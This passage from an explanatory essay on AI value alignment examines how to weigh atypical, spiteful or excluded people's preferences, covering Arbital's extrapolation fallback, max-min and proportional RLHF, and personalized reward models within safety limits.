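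Goodin tries to justify laundering by appealing to people's preferences about their own preferences. Someone who is ashamed of hating his brother, for example, might be glad if public decisions ignored his hatred. This argument would justify ignoring Fred's wish to kill Steve, but not ignoring the hatred of a man who is content with it.

Designers could also leave people's preferences unfiltered and instead forbid certain outcomes. Goodin calls this an output filter, as opposed to an input filter on preferences. Dworkin similarly argued that individuals need rights that the majority cannot override, because legislators cannot reliably separate voters' personal preferences from their external ones.

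A rule that nobody may be tortured requires no information about motives and would remove most of a spiteful minority's bargaining power. In Yudkowsky's example, 1% of people want to create hell for everyone else, which makes a random ballot worth −0.01 to the other 99%. If no one could create hell, even after winning the ballot, the worst outcome would be worth 0 and the ballot 0.99. But designers have to describe the forbidden outcomes in advance, and a superintelligent AI serving a cruel person might find terrible ones that they had not thought of.

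### The fallback for "selfish bastards"

Arbital's "selfish bastards" problem arises if 90% of people would, even after reflection, happily enslave artificial people. Its proposed safeguard begins with the check by the project's contributors, and excludes people only if the contributors reject the first result:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone on Earth as though nobody would check the result. If an extrapolated person worries about the check, the AI removes that worry, so that the prospect of being checked does not change the result.
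2. It extrapolates the project's contributors, weighted by how much they contributed. They may approve or reject the first result but not edit it. They must judge only whether it is too horrible to allow, without considering whether they would like the fallback better.
3. If they approve, the AI carries out everyone's extrapolated wishes, and nobody loses their say.
4. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again. This time, it discards any extrapolated decision-maker who, given unchecked power, would neither consult other people's extrapolated wishes nor care about their welfare.
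5. The contributors vote on the new result under the same conditions.
6. If they approve, the AI carries it out. Otherwise it shuts down safely, and the developers reconsider what to do.

The AI discards parts of an extrapolation, so it can exclude some of a person's possible preferences without excluding the whole person. Suppose Daniel's reflection could lead to several outcomes, and he would care about others in 30% of them. The fallback would seem to keep that 30% and discard the rest, regardless of his diagnosis or present opinions.

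Arbital defends the exclusion with an argument from reciprocity. Suppose Alice would ignore everybody else if she had the power, but demands that the contributors include her. They can answer that they may unilaterally leave her out if acting unilaterally is acceptable, and that she cannot defend what she would do herself if it isn't. Arbital suggests replying "Our own power may not be used against us" to anyone who objects that fairness requires running a fallback the contributors find horrible.

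This is a good answer to Alice, but it shows only that her complaint is inconsistent. Her mother, who would never treat anyone that way, could make the same complaint on her behalf without contradicting herself. The contributors would then need another reason, such as the danger to everyone else.

A second difficulty is that Arbital does not specify who counts as "others". The 90% in its example might treat one another well and mistreat only artificial people. If "others" means humans, the 90% pass the test, and the fallback does not address the problem it was meant to solve. If "others" includes artificial people, the AI excludes 90% of humanity. The designers would therefore have to settle the moral status of artificial people before running a procedure intended to leave such questions to everyone.

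The test might also pass some dangerous people. A fanatic who thought that torture would save heretics' souls might count as caring about their welfare. Under a similar but stricter test suggested on LessWrong, a person passes only if their extrapolated self would take into account the wishes of someone who unconditionally took theirs into account. A fanatic who would punish even a heretic who respected his wishes would fail, as would anyone completely selfish. A psychopathic person who was willing to reciprocate would pass.

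Arbital does not describe applying the test to the contributors, so an investor who would ignore everyone else if he had the power could lose his say in the fallback but keep his share of the vote on whether to run it. This would be unfair to Alice and would weaken the contributors' argument against her.

In Arbital's proposal, the contributors' extrapolated selves check the result, partly because developers who saw it would be tempted to change it. If the ancient Greeks had built such a system and looked at its recommendations, they might have been horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. Arbital also discusses letting one volunteer see the result and answer only "proceed" or "stop". Answering "stop" could set off explosives in the volunteer's room, so that the developers couldn't learn the reason.

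### The costs of leaving people out

People without a say depend on others to protect them. Baum thinks excluding children may do little harm if their parents are included, because parents invest heavily in their children. He worries more about future generations, whose interests most people value less than their own. People high in psychopathy may have nobody like a parent to speak for them, and much of the public fears them. An AI that followed everyone else's wishes might confine them or alter their minds without giving any weight to their objections. The thousands of people a test wrongly flagged would face the same treatment.

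Designers can reply that they care about excluded people's welfare, as they can care about animals without asking an AI to extrapolate what animals want. But welfare also depends on what a person wants. An autistic adult and his neighbors may disagree about whether he would be better off if he were neurotypical, and excluding him would leave that judgment to the neighbors.

Exclusion can also silence people who notice that the majority is wrong. Any test that treats typical judgments as correct will count dissent as a defect, so it would flag someone who objected to slavery in a society that accepted it. Like screening annotators for agreement, it could remove Ruth before Daniel. The autistic participants who refused money from an organization that exterminated stray animals could also look abnormal on such a test. Many unusual judgments are mistakes, and a sadist's wish to hurt someone is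 not evidence that the majority is wrong. A narrow ban on spiteful preferences would remove that wish while leaving people free to object to everything else.

Whoever controls the power to exclude people can use it for their own ends. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, lists excluding "social deviants" among the ethically defensible ways to decide who has standing. He warns that designers could work out which defensible option would produce the result they want and choose that one. Less scrupulous designers could simply give standing to their allies. In 2020 he had compared excluding psychopaths to taking the vote from felons, and in 2024 he included the rules on felons' voting rights among the American election rules that politicians have not always settled fairly.

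A small bias in a test could change a decision. Suppose people favor a policy by 52% to 48%, and a psychopathy test flags 15% of the policy's supporters but only 5% of its opponents. The test excludes about 10% of people, roughly as many as in the earlier calculation. The remaining supporters make up 44.2% of the original population and the remaining opponents 45.6%, so the policy loses. Designers who wanted this result could get it by choosing the questionnaire, without changing anyone's vote.

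## Giving atypical people a different weight or a model of their own

Besides counting everyone equally or leaving some people out, designers can include everyone but weight groups differently, or give each user a separate reward model.

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues, who proved that a single pooled reward must fall short for distinctive groups, propose training a system for whichever group it currently serves worst. This max-min method looks for the system with the highest value of

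lowest average reward of any group − β × distance from the starting model

where each group's reward comes from its own reward model. Developers rarely know who belongs to which group, so an algorithm first sorts the annotators. It begins with one rough reward model per group and repeats two steps:

1. Assign each annotator to the group whose reward model makes that person's recorded choices most probable.
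2. Refit each group's reward model to the choices of the annotators now assigned to it.

Then, in each round of training, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model to raise that reward. Another group may have the lowest average in the next round.

Max-min training produced film reviews that were both positive and short, whereas the pooled reward had produced long ones that the minority disliked. Chakraborty and colleagues also tested a larger model, Tulu2-7B, with 60 simulated annotators from two groups. The algorithm sorted all of them into the correct groups after four rounds. GPT-4 then compared the trained systems' answers with the original model's on 50 prompts. The table shows how often each trained system won by the second group's standards.

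| Training | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 60.0% | 56.0% | 55.6% |
| Pooled reward, groups of equal size | 52.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Pooled reward, second group outnumbered ten to one | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |

When the second group was heavily outnumbered, pooled training left it worse off than no training. Max-min training avoided this without making the first group worse off. But with only 50 prompts, differences of a few points could be due to chance. The sorting test used two groups of equal size, so it does not show that the algorithm can find a rare group.

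### When the worst-off group is small

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities. Max-min training served smaller minorities worse, and the two groups came close to parity only when the minority made up about 20% of the data.

The method fails because each group's reward model learns only from that group's annotators, and its error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. If psychopathic people supplied 1.2% of 10,000 comparisons, their reward model would learn from only 120, and its error would be about nine times that of a model fitted to all 10,000.

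Mukherjee and colleagues therefore learn features from everyone's data and use each group's own data mainly to learn how much weight it gives each feature. Autistic and neurotypical annotators, for example, might both consider intentions and outcomes when judging an accident but weigh them differently. The researchers compared the two methods on film reviews and on answers to school mathematics problems, where the minority wanted guiding questions and the majority wanted brevity. Higher scores are better for the minority.

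| Minority's share | Reviews: max-min | Reviews: shared features | Mathematics: max-min | Mathematics: shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | Not reported | Not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Max-min training with perfect knowledge of both groups' rewards would score 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on mathematics. Sharing features clearly helped the smallest minorities, but ordinary max-min did better than feature sharing on mathematics once the minority reached 15%.

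Rare moral groups might benefit less. The researchers told the algorithm which group each annotator belonged to, and in both tasks the minority shared one of the majority's concerns. If a group's moral view rested on a consideration hardly anyone else uses, the algorithm would have fewer features to reuse from other groups.

### How max-min can give spiteful people a veto

Suppose an assistant could handle requests for polite excuses in three ways. Under policy A, it writes any excuse, true or false. Under B, it suggests a truthful excuse and writes a false one only if the user insists. Under C, it refuses to help with any excuse.

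Most people (95%) want the help, and the other 5% are as scrupulous as Ruth, the annotator who objects to polite lies. Each group scores the policies from 0 to 10. In a second case, the scrupulous minority is replaced by a spiteful one that enjoys other people's frustration, so it always scores a policy at 10 minus the majority's score.

| Policy | Majority | Scrupulous minority | Lower of the two | Spiteful minority | Lower of the majority's and spiteful minority's scores |
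|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 7 | **7** | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 10 | 3 | 7 | **3** |

With the scrupulous minority, max-min selects B. Compared with A, the majority loses 2 points and the minority gains 6, which seems a reasonable compromise. With the spiteful minority, the same rule selects C, and the majority drops from 10 to 3 only because a few people dislike seeing it do well. If the system could mix policies, using A two times in seven and C the rest of the time, both groups would average 5, but the majority would still get only half of what it gets under A.

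The size of the minority makes no difference, because the rule depends only on the lowest score. One spiteful person in a million would have the same veto if the algorithm put that person in a separate group. An average weighted by group size would choose A in both cases, which denies the spiteful minority a veto but also overrides the scrupulous one. Designers could filter out spiteful preferences before applying max-min, but they would first have to detect those preferences.

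Indifferent people cause a different problem. Suppose Daniel, the annotator with little empathy, belonged to a group that scored every policy 2. The lowest score would then be 2 whatever the system did. Even though the group wasn't trying to block anything, the rule would give the system no basis for choosing between A, B and C, and no reason to help anyone else.

Identifying the worst-off group also requires an assumption about how the groups' rewards compare. Mukherjee and colleagues note that people's comparisons between options fix each group's reward only up to a constant. Adding 10 to all the scrupulous minority's scores would change none of its choices, but it would make the majority the worse-off group under every policy, and max-min would then choose A.

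*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that people can manipulate max-min training by misreporting their preferences. In its example, one annotator who disagrees with everyone else gains a large influence by exaggerating a preference about something that affects nobody's satisfaction. A manipulative person would be more likely to try this than a scrupulous one.

### Weights based on population share

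Another option is to give each group influence in proportion to its size. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that ordinary training can make a model always give the answer that a narrow majority prefers. They want the model to give each answer roughly in proportion to the share of people who rank it first.

The exact version of this rule is a random dictatorship, the same lottery that serves as the bargaining baseline in Arbital's parliament, except that here the system really draws a ballot each time. Lying gains a group nothing, since 4% of the population can never get its favorite answer more than 4% of the time. Kim and colleagues' own method approximates the rule and guarantees a weaker limit of

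γ₁ × the group's share + γ₂

where γ₁ is positive and the two constants add up to 1. A group can therefore make its answer certain only if it is the whole population.

The approximation is necessary because comparisons do not always show how many people rank each answer first. Suppose half of one population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Every comparison splits evenly in both populations, but nobody in the first ranks B first, while half of the second does. Kim and colleagues' algorithm computes which shares of first-place rankings are consistent with the comparisons and selects a system that suits those shares.

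Proportional influence keeps rare views from disappearing, but the replies that express them go to random users, few of whom share those views. If 1% of people were spiteful, their preferred answer would appear in one of every hundred replies, which could still do a lot of harm.

Designers could also give some people extra weight. In the flood-shelter example, each member of the impartial minority would have to count as 24 people for their answer to win the pooled comparison. In the youth-club example, where the majority was almost indifferent about taking money from a cruel company, a weight of about 1.2 would be enough. Halving the weight of the 1.2% of people who would count as psychopathic on the PCL-R would barely affect a close vote, and it would still require a test that wrongly flags many others.

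Keeping every rating is a simpler way to preserve people's natural share. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected ratings of AI responses from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and used them to train seven models. Training on all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes. This suggests that majority votes discard useful information, although part of the gain may come from having more training examples.

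### A reward model for each user

Ali and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Gordon and colleagues as evidence that modeling individual annotators recovers minority views that majority voting loses. A model that predicts each annotator separately can learn that Ruth objects to polite lies even if everyone else accepts them. Users need to be modeled individually too, but most will not answer hundreds of questions first.

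Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, infer a user's preferences from a few choices. One network, the encoder, reads the choices and turns them into a list of numbers, z, that summarizes what kind of user made them. A reward model then scores answers with z as an extra input:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A, z) − r(B, z))))

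This formula adds the term for the person that was missing from the Bradley-Terry formula. Training adjusts both networks to predict people's choices, with a penalty that keeps z from fitting chance patterns in a few answers. Nobody has to label the types of user in advance, but developers have to record which choices came from the same person.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users who each judged answers by a single quality, such as helpfulness or honesty, and removed comparisons on which all the users agreed. With two types of user, a small model's accuracy was 50% with a pooled reward and 75% with the method. With four types, it rose from 53% to 61%. Using the encoder to select the most informative questions also halved the number needed in simulated robot tasks.

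To compare scores between users, Poddar and colleagues replace each raw score with the probability that the user would prefer an answer to the alternatives. Every user's scores then run from 0 to 1, so nobody gains influence from having larger raw scores. But like pooling, this discards some information about how strongly people feel.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the method can fail without any obvious sign. When each user supplies little data and the reward model is powerful, the model may learn to ignore z and give everyone the same scores again. With four types of user, this happened at every setting they tried. Their larger model's accuracy was 57.1%, no better than the 57.4% for a pooled reward.

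Their remedy is to invent an opposite for each user by swapping the chosen and rejected answers. The encoder must then place the two on opposite sides of the scale, so z has to carry information about the user's preferences. This raised accuracy, but only to 62.2%.

A conversation may reveal more than a list of choices. In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), 21 people taught a system what they meant by respectful behavior on a simulated apple farm. They explained whether an agent had acted respectfully in several short scenes. A language model then guessed what their judgments depended on, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and suggested other things to consider. Nine more people did a similar exercise about ethical decisions by self-driving cars.

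The definitions varied widely, and the resulting personal models captured them more accurately than the baselines did. Asking for reasons could help distinguish a person who makes a choice out of compassion from one who makes the same choice out of spite, although the spiteful person could lie.

### Can developers find rare moral types?

None of these experiments looked for a group as rare as people high in psychopathy. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no number of anonymous comparisons can distinguish stable disagreement from chance, or from preferences that people formed only because they had to choose.

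Two changes to the form would help. Letting people decline to choose shows how many have no preference. Asking the same people twice separates stable disagreement from chance, because

disagreement between two people − disagreement between one person's two answers = τ / 2

where τ measures how much people's stable leanings vary. In the flood-shelter example, two random annotators disagree 22.9% of the time, while one annotator's two answers differ 18.0% of the time. The gap of 4.9 percentage points comes entirely from the 4% minority.

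To detect a gap this small at twice its standard error, developers would need about 250 people to answer the same question twice. If the minority were 1.2% of the population, they would need about 2,600. Even then, they would know only that a stable disagreement existed, not who disagreed or why.

Atypical people are easier to identify the more their answers differ from other people's. In the flood-shelter example, three repeated answers identify a member of the impartial minority fairly reliably, even if that minority is only 1.2% of people. Psychopathy is harder to detect because most of a psychopathic person's answers are ordinary. In the CNI example, the participant with weak sensitivity to norms accepted pointless harm 35% of the time, and the other participant 15%. If these rates held for psychopathic people and everyone else, and answers to different questions were independent, an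 average psychopathic person would have to answer about 36 such questions before the odds that they were psychopathic reached even. Poddar and colleagues imagine users answering two to eight questions.

Recruiting people from more countries or age groups would not necessarily help. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) argues that the useful kind of diversity is variation in the preferences that could change a system's recommendation, not demographic variety in general. To account for different moral types, developers would need to ask questions that those types answer differently, such as questions about accidental deaths in the case of autism.

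A personal model can still be useful if it doesn't identify a person's type. An assistant can learn that Ruth wants truthful excuses without knowing whether she is autistic, religious or just unusually honest. Not classifying her also reduces the risk of stereotyping her, and avoids creating a psychological diagnosis that someone could misuse.

### Users who prefer toxic replies

A system that learns what each user likes can learn bad preferences too. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,960 conversations between 1,394 people and 21 language models in the PRISM dataset. It used an automatic classifier to estimate how toxic (rude, disrespectful or unreasonable) each message was.

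Users generally rated toxic replies lower, but the effect was weaker when their own prompts were more toxic (interaction 0.244, interval 0.078 to 0.419). The models tended to answer toxic prompts with more toxicity, but also with more compassion. Kyrychenko and colleagues warn that personalization could create a feedback loop, in which a hostile user gets hostile replies, rates them well and gets more of them.

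The finding does not show that these users are cruel people. Someone may write a toxic message on a bad day, and PRISM does not measure psychopathic traits. What a system learns also depends on whether it is trained only on users' top choices or on their ratings. In conversations about controversial topics, more toxic replies were more likely to be the user's top choice, even though toxicity lowered ratings on average.

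### Personalizing within limits

The usual answer is to personalize a system only within fixed limits. In *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), universal values such as honesty and harmlessness set the boundaries, and the system satisfies personal preferences inside them. The survey's simplest model scores an answer for a user as

p₁ × r₁ + p₂ × r₂ + …

where each r rates the answer on one quality and each p, between −1 and 1, is how much the user likes that quality. A hostile user could have a negative p for kindness, and nothing in the formula itself would stop the system from being as unkind as possible.

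*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) also defends "bounded personalization". It responds to the objection that personalization destroys shared standards by arguing that universal safety rules can coexist with legitimate differences. But Dong, Hu and colleagues compared eight personalization methods on three datasets in *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) and found that personalization could worsen safety alignment by up to 20%.

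Someone also has to decide which differences are legitimate. If developers set the limits, they can forbid cruelty even when many users want it, and they can be held responsible for the rule. But Guan and colleagues warn that central control could impose the developers' values on everyone. A company might classify an autistic person's bluntness as rudeness, or an altruist's wish to donate a kidney as self-harm.

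Developers could instead learn the limits from users. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) splits each person's reward into an individual part and a shared safety part, and tries to recover the shared part from the crowd's choices. This reduces the developers' influence, but a popular preference can look like a safety rule. When most users favored one target and supplied ten times as much data as the others, a single reward model gave too much reward to behavior that matched the majority.

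The level of agreement required for a limit also matters. If everyone must support it, one sadist can block a rule against cruelty, but if a majority is enough, most people can forbid harmless conduct that they find strange. The best-justified limits protect people who would bear the consequences of a request, whether or not they are users.

### Private choices and choices that affect others

Personal models work best when the consequences fall mainly on the user. An autistic user who wants to leave a party early can be advised to do so while another is encouraged to stay, and nobody else has to accept either preference. Ruth's model can give her truthful excuses without taking polite lies away from the majority who like them.

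When other people bear the consequences, the user's satisfaction is a poor guide. If Daniel asks for help with a prank that will terrify his flatmate, a model that predicts his preferences perfectly will recommend a frightening prank, because the flatmate supplied none of the training data. Similarly, giving each occupant of a self-driving car a personal reward model would not help the people outside it.

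Some decisions also have to be the same for everybody. A city can have only one policy on stray animals, and an AI powerful enough to shape the world's future cannot give every person a different world. Designers would still need a rule for combining people's values, even if they had an accurate model of each person.

The options therefore help different people:

| Group | Max-min | Population-share weights | Personal models within limits |
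|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic people with unusual judgments | Helps if the algorithm finds them and has enough data | Keeps their views visible but gives them little influence | Helps with their own lives; harms them if the limits treat harmless differences as faults |
| Extraordinary altruists | Could block policies that neglect strangers | Gives their concern for strangers very little influence | Supports their own generosity but not their wishes for society |
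| People high in psychopathy who are not spiteful | Helps if they have distinct needs, but indifference can leave the rule unable to choose | Gives them a small say without a veto | Helps with private goals and blocks those that harm others |
| Spiteful people | Gives them a veto at everyone else's expense | Limits their influence but can still carry out some cruel wishes | Serves their harmless wishes and blocks the cruel ones if the limits work |

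Extraordinary altruists gain less from personal models than one might expect from the table. An assistant could learn that a kidney donor gives great weight to strangers' needs and advise her accordingly. But much of what she wants concerns how strangers fare, and other people make most of the decisions that affect them.
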